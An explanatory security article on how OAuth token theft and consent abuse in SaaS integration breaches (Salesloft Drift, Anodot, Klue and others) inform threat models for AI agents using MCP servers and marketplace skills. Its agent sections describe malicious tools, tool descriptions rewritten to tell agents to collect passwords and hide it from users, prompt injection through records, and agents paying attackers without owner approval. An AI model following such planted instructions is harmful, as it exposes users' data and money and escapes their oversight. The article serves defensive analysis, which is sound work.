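# What SaaS integration breaches reveal about threat models for tool-using AI agents

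## How applications and AI agents get access to online accounts

Between August 2025 and June 2026, intruders took over the access that three software vendors had to their customers' accounts and used it to copy records from hundreds of companies. AI agents get access to accounts through the same mechanism.

The vendors, Salesloft, Gainsight and Klue, all sell products that connect to Salesforce, where companies keep records of their customers and sales. Salesforce is software as a service (SaaS), which means that the company that sells it also runs it, and customers use it over the internet. Most companies connect such a service to their mail, their calendars and the products of smaller firms. Each connection, or integration, needs permission to read or change data in the account. An AI agent, a model that chooses and carries out actions in other software, needs that permission too.

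Applications usually get access through OAuth, a standard that lets one application act on an account in another without learning the password. Before OAuth, people gave the application their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this caused. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. Anyone who broke into the application got the password and everything it protected. OAuth fixed most of these problems but only reduced the last one, because someone who breaks into the application no longer gets the password but still gets whatever the application could reach.

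### One grant, step by step

Suppose a company keeps its customer database on a SaaS platform, and Dana, who works in sales, wants to try a forecasting tool from another firm. The tool needs to read the database to be useful.

1. Dana clicks "connect". The tool sends her browser to the platform's authorization server, the system that issues credentials, along with a request for the access it needs.
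2. Dana logs in on the platform's own page, with a second factor such as a code from her phone if her company demands one. The tool never receives her password.
3. The platform shows her a consent screen with the tool's name and a list of what it will be able to do. Behind each item is a scope, a label for one kind of permission, such as reading customer records or changing them. Each platform invents its own scopes, and they are meant for software, so the wording Dana reads is the platform's translation.
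4. Dana approves. The platform sends her browser back to the tool with a temporary code, and the tool exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that stands for the permission she has just given.
5. The tool attaches the access token to every request for records. The platform checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then returns the data.
6. Access tokens often expire quickly. To save Dana from approving the tool again each time, the platform can issue a refresh token as well, which the tool sends to the authorization server in return for a new access token.

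Dana takes part only in the first four steps. After that, the tool can fetch records overnight or while she is on holiday. The arrangement is meant to keep the forecast running without a fresh login every hour. The drawback is standing access, which is permission that stays valid whether or not anyone still uses it.

How long access lasts depends on the platform's settings. In the defaults described in an older Salesforce guide, *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App*, any user could approve an application for herself, and a refresh token worked until someone revoked it. Salesforce has since tightened the rules for applications that its partners supply to more than two customers. *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* gave those partners until 11 May 2026 to adopt refresh tokens that change at every use, expire after 30 days without use, and work only from approved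 network addresses. Each use restarts the 30-day count, however, so an integration that runs every night never reaches the limit.

### Why a stolen token works

According to *Beyond bearer tokens*, a chapter of the textbook *OAuth 2 in Action*, bearer tokens are by far the most common type of access token in OAuth systems, and designers chose them deliberately, partly because they are simple. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion document on this type of token, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving possession of a secret key. The platform in Dana's case checks the token but not who is holding it, as a cloakroom attendant checks only the ticket. Sender-constrained tokens, which work only for the client that holds a matching key, are the exception.

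Refresh tokens are a little harder to exploit than access tokens. An application that runs on a vendor's servers normally has to present its own secret along with the refresh token, so a thief may need both. This gives some protection if the token leaks by itself, but much less against an intruder inside the vendor's systems, who may well find both. A stolen refresh token is also more useful to a thief, because it can keep producing new access tokens for months, while the sample access token in Jones and Hardt's document lasts one hour.

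Changing the password after this kind of break-in often achieves nothing, because the platform checked Dana's password and second factor only once, when she logged in to approve the tool. Later requests carry only the token. Microsoft's guide for administrators, *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants*, warns that neither a password reset nor a second login factor is effective against a malicious application that a user has already approved. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn trusted OAuth apps into cloud backdoors* reported the same warning from researchers at the security company Proofpoint about applications that intruders set up inside an organisation's own cloud account.

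Platforms differ on whether changing a password ends an application's access. Google cancels access and refresh tokens after a password change if they give access to certain products, especially mail, but Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* exempts applications built on the company's Apps Script service, even those that read mail. MITRE's *Cloud Application Integration* (2025), an entry in the US non-profit's catalogue of attack methods, warns that an integration may stay valid even after a company has disabled the account of the person who approved it. If Dana left her job, the forecasting tool might still have access. The reliable remedy is to revoke the grant itself, which requires someone to know that it exists.

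### When the application is an agent

A language model without tools can only tell the user what steps to take, as Granados (2026) describes, and the user has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email. An agent does these things itself through a connector to each service.

Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools and data to AI agents, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A service provider runs an MCP server, which presents a list of available actions, such as searching records or creating a ticket. The agent's software includes an MCP client, which calls them. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. (Automated systems download the same package again and again, so this is not a count of agents or users. Still, the standard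 is plainly in wide use.)

MCP bases its permission system on OAuth for servers that an agent reaches over the web. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the MCP client has the same role as Dana's forecasting tool, and the MCP server has the same role as the platform. The user approves the access in a browser, and the client receives an access token, perhaps with a refresh token. The client then sends the access token as a bearer token with every request. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, therefore sees MCP more as established OAuth practice in a new setting than as a new architecture.

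The match is not perfect. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs on the user's own machine takes its credentials, which may be of any type, from the local environment. An MCP server must also refuse tokens meant for other services and must not pass the client's token on to them. A server that connects to a Salesforce account, for example, therefore needs a second credential for Salesforce, so an intruder could steal a credential from either of two places.

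The larger difference is in how an agent uses its permission. Dana's forecasting tool runs prewritten code. It may have permission to read the whole database, but it reads the same few fields every night. With an agent, a model selects the requests at run time, based on what the user wants and what it has found so far. It might look up one phone number on Monday and export a year of accounts on Tuesday. An overly broad scope that did no harm in the forecasting tool may therefore matter a good deal in an agent, and defenders have a much less regular pattern to compare against when they look for unusual activity.

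Agents also accumulate access. Tabata points out that one Model Context Protocol (MCP) client may connect to many servers, and an agent can keep working long after the user's last message. If a server refuses a request because the client lacks permission, the client can ask for more mid-task. Under the MCP procedure, it requests everything it asked for before plus the new permission. This keeps it from losing permissions it needs elsewhere, but its permissions grow as the task proceeds, and no step in the procedure reduces them.

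Much of the text that agents read comes from strangers. For example, anyone who fills in a contact form can add words to a customer record. A forecasting tool that reads the record treats those words as data, but an agent may follow them as if they were instructions from its user, a failure known as prompt injection.

### Threat models and a three-step argument

A threat model is an organised account of what could go wrong with a system. It covers the assets worth protecting, the adversaries who might want them, the entry points open to those adversaries, the assumptions on which the defence rests, and the consequences if an assumption fails. OAuth has a published threat model of its own, which Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, updated in January 2025 in the light of practical experience. For Dana's company, a first sketch might look like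 this:

| Part | The forecasting tool | An agent connected to the same database and to Dana's mail |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Customer records; the tool's tokens | The same, plus her mail and the ability to send it |
| Adversaries | Thieves who want the records | The same thieves, plus anyone who can put text in front of the agent |
| Entry points | Dana's consent; the vendor's store of tokens | The same for each connector, plus the mail and records the agent reads |
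| Assumptions | Only the vendor has the token | The same, and the agent does only what Dana wants |
| Consequences | Theft of every record the token covers | Theft, plus changes and messages in Dana's name |

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue gives security teams a shared vocabulary for attackers' methods, and two of its categories matter most here. *Steal Application Access Token* covers the theft of tokens from systems that store them and malicious applications that users approve by mistake. *Cloud Application Integration* covers intruders who add an integration, or take over an existing one, to keep their access. MITRE files it under persistence, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense defines as keeping access through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. *Steal Application Access Token* is rather broad for planning a defence, because it includes both employees' mistaken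 approvals, which an employer can prevent, and break-ins at vendors, over which the employer has little power.

From all this a security team might reason as follows:

1. AI agents hold the same kind of credential as SaaS integrations.
2. Attacks on those integrations used the credential and needed no flaw in the platform.
3. So the same attacks work against agents.

The first premise is sound for agents that connect to remote services through MCP with authorization turned on, but less certain for other agents. It also fits the view of NIST, the US standards institute, that many agent security problems have existed in identity management for decades.

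Microsoft provides good evidence for the second premise, that the weakness lay outside the platform's code. Its researchers studied campaigns against Salesforce customers from mid-2025 to mid-2026, including the Salesloft, Gainsight and Klue breaches. They attributed the intrusions to the abuse of trusted OAuth connections, not to any vulnerability inherent to Salesforce. The intruders' activity often looked just like the integration's normal work. There were still security failures elsewhere, such as at Klue, where an intruder got into the vendor's own system. A platform can also still be at fault for its default settings, which help determine how long a stolen token stays useful.

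The conclusion also rests on the unstated premise that agents' tokens are no better protected than vendors' tokens. A platform that accepts a bearer token does not check whether a fixed program or a language model normally uses it, so a token is not safer just because an agent holds it. But the company that runs an agent could make its tokens short-lived, limit their scope or tie them to a key, and then a theft like the one that worked against Salesloft might give the attacker little access. Breaches of agent services are the best evidence of whether companies do this.

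Even if the argument holds, it doesn't cover attacks that act on the agent's own decisions. An attacker who plants text for an agent to read doesn't need to steal a credential from a vendor, because the agent makes the request itself with a valid token, and the request passes all the platform's checks. Dana's forecasting tool makes no decisions of this kind, so a threat model based only on breaches of tools like it would miss these attacks.

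## Malicious applications that users approve

An attacker may be able to get a company's customer records without breaking into any system, by registering an application, giving it a familiar name and persuading an employee to approve it. In this kind of attack, known as consent abuse, the grant is technically valid, but the attacker has deceived the employee about who will receive the access.

The OAuth procedure works as designed, on the platform's real pages, and Dana is mistaken only about who made the application.

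In password phishing, by contrast, the victim types a password into a page that imitates the real one. Checking the address carefully can expose the fake, and a security key that works only on the genuine site can stop the attack. Neither precaution helps Dana, because she is on the genuine site.

Token theft requires no mistake by the user, because the intruder takes a token that the platform issued to a legitimate application. Consent abuse adds an unfamiliar application to the company's list, where an administrator can find and remove it, but when a token is stolen, the logs record the thief's activity under the name of an application that the company chose and trusts.

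### The Google Docs worm of 2017

In early May 2017, Gmail users received invitations to open a Google document, apparently from people they knew. According to Google (2017), the link led to the attacker's application, which asked for access to the user's account. If the user agreed, the application sent the same invitation to the user's contacts, so the attack spread like a worm. The sign-in pages were Google's own, and Gizmodo pointed out that Google had let the attacker register the application under the name "Google Docs".

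Google said that fewer than 0.1% of its users were affected and that it ended the campaign within an hour. Press reports of more than a million victims came from applying that percentage to Gmail's more than one billion users, as Gizmodo explained, so the figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate. In a statement reproduced by Fordham University (2017), Google said that the campaign had used people's contact information and that its investigations had found no other exposed data.

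Google could act this fast because it ran the platform. It revoked all the access users had granted to the attacker, without waiting for any of them to notice.

A week later, Google made such impostors harder to create. *Updating developer identity guidelines and registration processes to protect users* (Agarwal, 2017) announced a stricter registration process and reminded developers that an application's name should be unique and should not copy others. Google also added a warning screen for applications it had not verified. Users had to type "continue" to get past it, according to eWeek's *Google Strengthens Protections Against Unverified Web Apps*. This interrupts the habit of clicking through, but the user still makes the decision and may still be deceived.

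### The false Data Loader of 2025

Eight years later, extortionists got the same kind of approval over the telephone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes how a group tracked as UNC6040 called employees, often in English-speaking branches of multinational companies, while posing as IT support staff. The callers guided them through approving an application on Salesforce's own setup page. The application was often a modified copy of Data Loader, Salesforce's program for importing and exporting records in bulk, so a request for broad access would not have looked odd.

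The false application had the privileges of the employee who approved it, so the loss depended partly on how much data that employee could see, and also on how quickly the company noticed. In one intrusion, the callers had copied about 10% of the data when the victim detected them and revoked their access. In another, they extracted entire tables. Not every loss came through the approved application. Some callers also phished for passwords and login codes, and the group used stolen credentials to get into victims' accounts on other services, such as Microsoft 365.

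In June 2025, the same month Google's researchers published their warning about the group, similar activity affected one of Google's own Salesforce instances, which held contact details and notes on small and medium-sized businesses. The intruders copied data for a short time before they lost access. Google described the data as basic and largely public business information, and finished notifying those affected on 8 August.

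Google Threat Intelligence Group named no other victim. Microsoft saw related activity at many organisations in retail, education, manufacturing and other industries. However, its account also covers intruders who used stolen integration tokens, so it does not show how many companies the callers deceived.

Some victims heard nothing for months before their employees received calls or emails demanding payment in bitcoin within 72 hours. The senders and callers claimed to belong to the hacking group ShinyHunters. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought the delay might mean UNC6040 had passed the data to a partner who specialised in extortion. Harm to victims is well established in these cases. Removing the application stops further copying but doesn't undo the theft of records already copied.

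The group later replaced Data Loader with its own applications, registered through accounts it had taken over from unrelated organisations, so a ban on fake copies of one product would not have stopped it for long. The method was still in use in January 2026, when *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, warned that callers posing as outside suppliers were persuading help desk staff to approve malicious applications.

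### Careless users or careless defaults

In response to the 2025 campaign, a Salesforce spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that such calls are scams "designed to exploit gaps in individual users' cybersecurity awareness and best practices". Placing the weakness in the users is partly fair, since the employees did approve the application and could have ended the call and rung their own help desk, as Mandiant advises anyone who doubts a caller to do.

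Training makes each call less likely to succeed, but a caller can try many employees at a large company and needs only one to agree. Google's own loss suggests that having experts somewhere in the company is not enough protection either.

Other critics blame the platforms. After the 2017 worm, Tom's Hardware argued that Google, Facebook, Twitter and the companies building on them had trained people not to think about requests for access, because the companies wanted everything to be "frictionless". Salesforce's older default settings support this criticism. They let any user approve an application for themselves, so a malicious caller could target any employee.

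A platform can reply that its customers were free to change those settings. Google Threat Intelligence Group takes roughly this position, citing shared responsibility and advising customers to let only a few trusted administrators authorise new applications. But specialists can still be deceived, as Mandiant's help desk cases show, and the restriction slows down every employee with a legitimate reason to connect an application.

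The platform's defaults still seem the better place to intervene, because a protective default also covers customers who would never find the setting and switch it on themselves. Salesforce itself has since restricted applications that an administrator has not approved, which suggests that awareness was not the whole problem.

### Malicious tools for agents

An agent gains abilities when someone connects a tool to it, and the tool's maker may be dishonest. If the tool is a remote MCP server with authorization turned on, the user may see a consent screen much like Dana's. But many tools are programs that run on the user's own computer, and the user approves them by installing them. The user sees no list of scopes, and the program can normally do anything on that computer that the user can do.

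In September 2025, researchers found postmark-mcp, the first malicious MCP server they had found in real use. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. The security company Koi discovered that from version 1.0.16 onwards, the server also sent a hidden copy of every message to its developer. The developer had taken code that Postmark publishes on GitHub and uploaded it under the same name to npm, a public software registry. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own server on npm.

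Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, at about 300 organisations, which would mean 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. That estimate rests on several assumptions, and neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim. The code worked, so anyone who sent mail through it exposed that mail to the developer, but the published evidence doesn't establish how much mail was exposed.

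The dates make it hard to believe Koi's further claim that the tool had become part of developers' daily work over 15 benign versions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September, so the benign versions appear to have lasted about two days. If these dates are right, the developer needed very little time to win people's trust. OSV, a public database, listed the package as malicious on 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

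He deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept working. In 2017, Google could cut off the fake Google Docs application for everyone, whereas each postmark-mcp user had to hear about the problem and remove the package.

Attackers targeted OpenClaw, an AI agent that users extend with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub, on a larger scale. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that directs the agent's work. At the start of February 2026, Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. That campaign's skills led to malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

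*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains why the campaign was easy to carry out. A publisher needed only one file and an account more than a week old, and the marketplace did not tie accounts to verified identities. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, so a cautious user who picked the most popular skill could end up with a malicious one.

Later counts vary widely, and their methods differ. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a count by the security team Antiy CERT, which included the output of suspect publishers. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) used automated analysis to find candidates, then confirmed cases by running and reading them. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counted only severe cases that its researchers had confirmed by hand, and they did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged.

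| Count | Skills examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February 2026 | Output of 12 publisher accounts | At least 1,184 |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, 20 April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | A historical copy of ClawHub | 76 |

The malicious share fell from about 12% in Koi's first audit to about 1% in April, but the methods differ too much to say how far this reflects removals, the growth of the marketplace or stricter counting. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they came from a few large campaigns, so one prolific publisher can change the total substantially. None of these figures measure the number of victims, since a malicious skill may never be installed, and Koi did not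 report how many people had lost anything.

ClawHub removed most of the malicious skills that researchers found. Of the 627 from April, only 23 were still identifiable in the registry on 15 July. In February, OpenClaw had begun scanning every new skill with VirusTotal, a malware-detection service, and rescanning all active skills daily. It warned users that this was "not a silver bullet". Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Another security company had publicly disclosed one of them in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

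Security scanners disagree about what is malicious. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw marketplace, reports that three scanners gave conflicting results on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. A clean result from one scanner is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe to install.

Attackers kept trying in the second half of 2026. In July, Palmer (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the security company ESET had seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. In August, Fogel (2026) described in *Deadbugz* a malicious MCP server that someone had tried to add to other people's software projects by proposing 23 changes, most of them to configuration files. When Fogel's team checked, none of the projects had merged the change through GitHub's normal procedure, and no victim is known.

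A case that became public at the end of November provides better evidence of harm. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports research by the security company Apiiro into servers that posed as helpers for cryptocurrency traders. The servers installed malware that replaced a payment address copied by the user with one of the attackers' addresses. Those addresses had received about $49,900, at mid-November prices. That figure is money received, not confirmed losses, and Apiiro published no victim count. The same operation had also run an earlier malware campaign, so some of the money may have nothing to do with MCP. Even so, real people probably lost money.

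In Apiiro's test, the malware started before the agent had called any tool, so a prompt asking the user to approve a tool call would have come too late. The user had already given the consent that mattered by installing the server and pointing the agent at it. The evidence for that decision was largely fake, since 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had endorsed, copied or posted on the attackers' projects looked as if they had been created in batches.

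### Tools that turn malicious after approval

A user who read every line of postmark-mcp on 16 September 2025 would have found a mail tool with no malicious code. An update the next day added a line that copied users' mail to a stranger.

In the ordinary sense, Dana consented to the tool she had read and perhaps to reasonable improvements, but not to the theft of her mail. If her software fetches the newest version automatically, however, her approval on the 16th also covers whatever the developer publishes on the 17th.

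SaaS integrations have always had this weakness. The forecasting vendor could rewrite its program tomorrow and Dana's grant would stay valid, because the grant specifies only an application and a list of scopes. It doesn't restrict how the application behaves within those scopes. The same lesson applies to agents with little adjustment.

Agents add a new place where the change can happen. An MCP server describes each of its tools, and the agent's model reads these descriptions when choosing what to do. The server in Fogel's case offered tools for formatting and summarising text, and at first it did only that. After a few ordinary uses, it kept the tools' harmless names but returned different descriptions, containing instructions to look for passwords and keys on the user's computer and to hide this from the user.

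Fogel proposes that the agent's software record a fingerprint of the tool descriptions when the user approves them. If the descriptions change, the software should tell the user and ask for approval again before the tool can influence any sensitive action. This would probably have caught the server he studied but missed postmark-mcp, where the program's code changed and, according to Koi, nothing else did. Staying on a reviewed version would have protected postmark-mcp's users, although people who never update also miss bug fixes.

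Neither measure helps when the approved tool fetches its content from elsewhere each time it runs. Unit 42 found a financial advice skill that loaded its list of recommended products from the publisher's website at every use. The publisher earned commission on those products and could change the list without changing the skill. *MalSkillBench* describes a more serious case, in which using a skill once made the agent fetch and run the attacker's code in every later session, even those that didn't use the skill.

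Renewed consent also has a drawback, because legitimate tools change often and users who have to approve every change will soon do so without reading. Reading may not help much either, since the theft in postmark-mcp took a single line of code. A company can instead have specialists keep a list of permitted tools, but if the list permits a tool by name and not by version, a malicious update will still get through.

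Dana can consent to a changing tool only by agreeing to limits that hold whatever the tool becomes, because she cannot agree in advance to behaviour that does not exist yet. These limits have to be finer than most scopes are today. Permission to send mail includes permission to send a copy to a stranger, so a narrow "send only" scope would not have stopped postmark-mcp. A rule restricting which addresses the tool may write to might have stopped it.

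### Tools that an agent installs by itself

Koi wrote about the OpenClaw skills in the voice of an agent that regularly installed new skills from the marketplace. The narrator is partly a literary device, but a real agent could do the same. That makes consent harder to judge, because it is unclear whether a user has consented to a malicious tool that their agent installed while they were asleep.

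If Dana tells her agent to find and install whatever it needs, she has arguably approved the applications it chooses, because she delegated the choice. Similarly, an employer who gives an assistant a company card has agreed to purchases in general and usually has to accept a bad one.

But consenting to an application means agreeing that a particular party may have access, and here nobody has considered that party. Dana approved a way of choosing tools, but she never saw the publisher's name or what the tool could reach. It seems more accurate to say that she authorised the installation and that nobody consented to the publisher's access. This distinction may matter little for deciding who pays for the damage, but it matters for a threat model, because someone who sees "approved" in a log would assume a human check that never took place.

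The agent's own check is a poor substitute for a person's review because the publisher writes most of the text the model uses to choose a skill. Malicious skills also exploit the model's reliance on that text after installation. *MalSkillBench* notes that they run in the middle of a user's task, where the attacker can present reading credentials as a routine part of setting up a login. OpenClaw advises users to review the permissions a skill requests and to start with publishers they trust, but this advice assumes that a person does the checking.

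One of the five skills Unit 42 documented directed agents to pay cryptocurrency into the skill operator's wallet, as part of a scheme to push up the price of a new token. The agents paid without further approval from their owners. If Dana's agent may install tools from an open marketplace, anyone who can publish there has a possible route to her database and mail, so her threat model has to list those publishers as adversaries.

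## Vendors that hold access tokens for hundreds of customers

An attacker who deceives Dana gets into one company's account and has to deceive someone else to reach a second. The vendor of her forecasting tool is a more rewarding target because it holds a token for every customer that has connected a database, including her company.

Token custody means that one vendor stores many customers' tokens, so a breach of that vendor exposes them all. Companies that sell integrations can hardly avoid it. Their products work while customers are away, so the vendor must keep each token where its software can use it without anyone's help. Encryption protects the tokens if someone steals a disk or a backup. But the software has to decrypt each token before using it, and an intruder who controls the software can copy the token then.

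A rough calculation shows why an attacker might target a vendor that holds many customers' tokens. Suppose that breaking into the vendor takes *k* times as much work as talking one employee into approving a malicious application, and that both attempts are equally likely to succeed. If the vendor has *N* customers, the attacker gets *N/k* times as many victims for the same work. With 300 customers and a break-in that takes fifty times as much work, the attacker gets six times as many victims. These numbers are invented, and a real attacker would do somewhat worse, because some customers connect nothing of value and someone may cut off the access before the attacker has reached them all. Still, once the attacker has the tokens, each further victim takes almost no extra work, since a script can copy one customer's records as easily as another's.

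When a vendor holds a company's access tokens, the company's safety also depends less on its own security. Dana's employer may have a large security team, but an intruder can avoid it by defeating the forecasting firm's smaller one. The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach* (2026) places the attack surface in the security of every vendor in the supply chain rather than that of the target company. That is a little too strong, because the customer still decides which records a vendor's token can reach, although it has no say in how well the vendor guards the token.

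### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft sells software for sales teams. In 2024 it bought Drift, an AI chatbot company. According to The Record, Drift's product tracks a business's dealings with its customers and usually connects to Salesforce. Drift therefore held tokens for many businesses' Salesforce accounts.

The break-in began months before any customer lost data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* (2025) quotes Salesloft's statement on the findings of Mandiant's investigation. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies keep their source code. The intruder downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that run on GitHub. During the same months, the intruder explored the systems that run Salesloft and Drift, although Salesloft told customers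 it had found no evidence of anything there beyond limited reconnaissance (The Hacker News, 2025). The intruder then got into Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services, a cloud platform, and took the tokens for customers' integrations.

CyberScoop pointed out in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. Other vendors can learn from the case that access to source code may lead to customers' tokens, but they can't learn which mistake let the intruder in.

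*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an intruder who used Drift's tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce instances. An instance is one customer's separate copy of the service, with its own users and records. The researchers, who work for Google, judged that the intruder mainly wanted credentials, because the intruder searched the copied records for passwords and keys to other systems.

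On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift application's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Salesloft believed at the time that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the link between Workspace and Drift, and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

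The intruder had broken into a store of tokens for Salesforce and other platforms. The first victims lost Salesforce data, so it was easy at first to mistake the incident for a Salesforce problem, and a company that used Drift only for email had no obvious reason to worry. When a vendor that holds tokens is breached, each customer needs to know everything the vendor held on its behalf, which may extend beyond the service named in the news.

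The intruder could not exceed the access the tokens granted. In Workspace, that meant only the mailboxes someone had specifically connected to Drift.

### Drift's AI was not the way in

Some reports gave the impression that the attackers had turned an AI agent against its owners. For example, iTnews' *Salesloft hacked via GitHub and AWS in March, Mandiant finds* (2025) describes Drift as an AI chat agent that the attackers used to compromise Salesforce instances. A reader who has heard of prompt injection might assume that the attackers got customer records by sending the agent a cleverly worded message.

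According to the published accounts, the intruder stole tokens from the cloud environment behind Drift and used them to send requests to Salesforce. The chatbot did not need to read anything or make any decision, and the same theft would have worked against a calendar product that held the same tokens. Salesloft has left parts of the intrusion unexplained, so a manipulated model could have been involved, but nobody has published evidence of one and the known steps do not require it.

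Drift's vendor had an AI product, but it kept customers' tokens as other integration vendors do and lost them in the same way. The breach is therefore a poor example of an attack on an agent's judgement.

### Anodot, April 2026

Intruders stole tokens from Gainsight's applications in November 2025, again to reach Salesforce. Most of the data stolen in the breach of Anodot, an analytics company, came from a platform other than Salesforce.

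Anodot's product connects to the places where its customers store data. On 4 April 2026, Anodot reported broad outages of its connectors to two Amazon services and to Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse where companies combine data from many systems for analysis (Cardiet, 2026, *Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS*). Three days later, the press reported that intruders were using tokens stolen from Anodot to access its customers' data. teiss' *Data theft attacks hit Snowflake customers following SaaS integrator breach* reported that more than a dozen companies were affected. The intruders tried the tokens on numerous cloud services, but most of the thefts were from Snowflake, according to *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* (2026), an alert from RH-ISAC, an industry group that shares threat information.

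Anodot's customers lost data from Snowflake by the same route as in the Salesforce thefts, so the more likely common cause is that vendors hold their customers' access tokens. If every case had involved Salesforce, something peculiar to its design could reasonably have explained the thefts.

One of the victims was Rockstar Games, the studio behind *Grand Theft Auto*. By 11 April, the extortion group ShinyHunters had named Rockstar on its website and set a deadline of 14 April. Cardiet reports that part of the data leaked after the deadline passed. Rockstar described the stolen data as "non-material company information", while AlgeriaTech's *One Breach, Dozens of Victims* (2026) cites reports that it included financial records. Both can be true, because "material" in business usually means important enough to affect an investor's decision, and much confidential information is not that important.

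Vimeo, the video-hosting company, also confirmed a theft. ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Linked to Anodot Incident, Impacting Some User Data* (2026) lists the stolen data as technical information, video titles and, in some cases, email addresses. Within a week, the attackers had released more than 106 gigabytes after ransom talks reportedly failed, and ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Affecting 119,000 Users* (2026) counts 119,000 different email addresses in the data. Those people had given their details to Vimeo, and most had probably never heard of Anodot. They could not have checked its security or refused to deal with it.

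### Klue, June 2026

The Klue breach is unusually well documented because Klue published its investigators' findings and several of its customers are security companies that examined their own logs.

Klue, a market intelligence company based in Vancouver, gathers information about a customer's competitors and delivers it to the customer's sales staff. To do this, it connects to the systems the staff work in. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), a notice from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists nine services for which Klue used customers' tokens, including Salesforce, Slack, Zoom and Google Drive.

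According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), which reports the findings of the security company CrowdStrike, the intruder used a GitHub personal access token on 11 June to add code to Klue's integration service. Such a token lets software act on GitHub with a user's permissions. The added code collected customers' credentials, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. LastPass, a password manager company and one of the victims, described the stolen tokens as ones that "Klue held for many of its customers".

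Scripts then copied customers' records for roughly 24 hours, according to ReliaQuest, a security company that found the activity while monitoring its clients' systems. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reports that estimate and a burst of nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes. Huntress (2026), a security company that lost data, concluded from the files that the thieves had exported everything they could reach, including useless system logs.

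Salesforce noticed suspicious activity from Klue's integration service before Klue did, and alerted Klue on 12 June. Klue said that it shut down the affected servers, disabled the compromised GitHub tokens and replaced its OAuth credentials the same morning. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the revocation for all customers to 13 June, so Klue may have dealt with Salesforce first and the other services a day later. CrowdStrike found no sign of the intruder in Klue's systems after 12 June, or at any time in the parts unrelated to the integration service.

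#### The forgotten credential

The intruder apparently got in with a credential that was about four years old. Huntress understood that Klue had created it to test an integration with another company's product, then abandoned the project and left the credential active. According to The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it*, Klue said the credential dated from 2022 and a limited pilot programme, but did not identify whom it had been issued to or why it still worked.

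Klue's later summary of the CrowdStrike investigation refers only to a "previously compromised" GitHub token and doesn't mention the pilot or the year. The two accounts probably describe the same credential, but the intruder may have used one credential to get in and another to change the code. CrowdStrike could not determine how the intruder obtained the GitHub token.

If the accounts describe the same credential, Klue had left standing access in place in its own systems, as Dana's employer might with the forecasting tool. Dana's forgotten grant would expose one company, whereas Klue's credential exposed current customers who had nothing to do with the pilot, some of whom may not yet have been customers when it took place.

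#### What the customers lost

Victims have described thefts involving two of the nine services, Salesforce and Gong, which records and analyses sales calls. Gong's *Klue Security Incident* (2026) says the intruder may have seen names, job titles and email addresses of some customers' staff, but no recordings or transcripts. The intruder took business contacts, price quotes and sales notes from Salesforce, as well as support cases at some companies.

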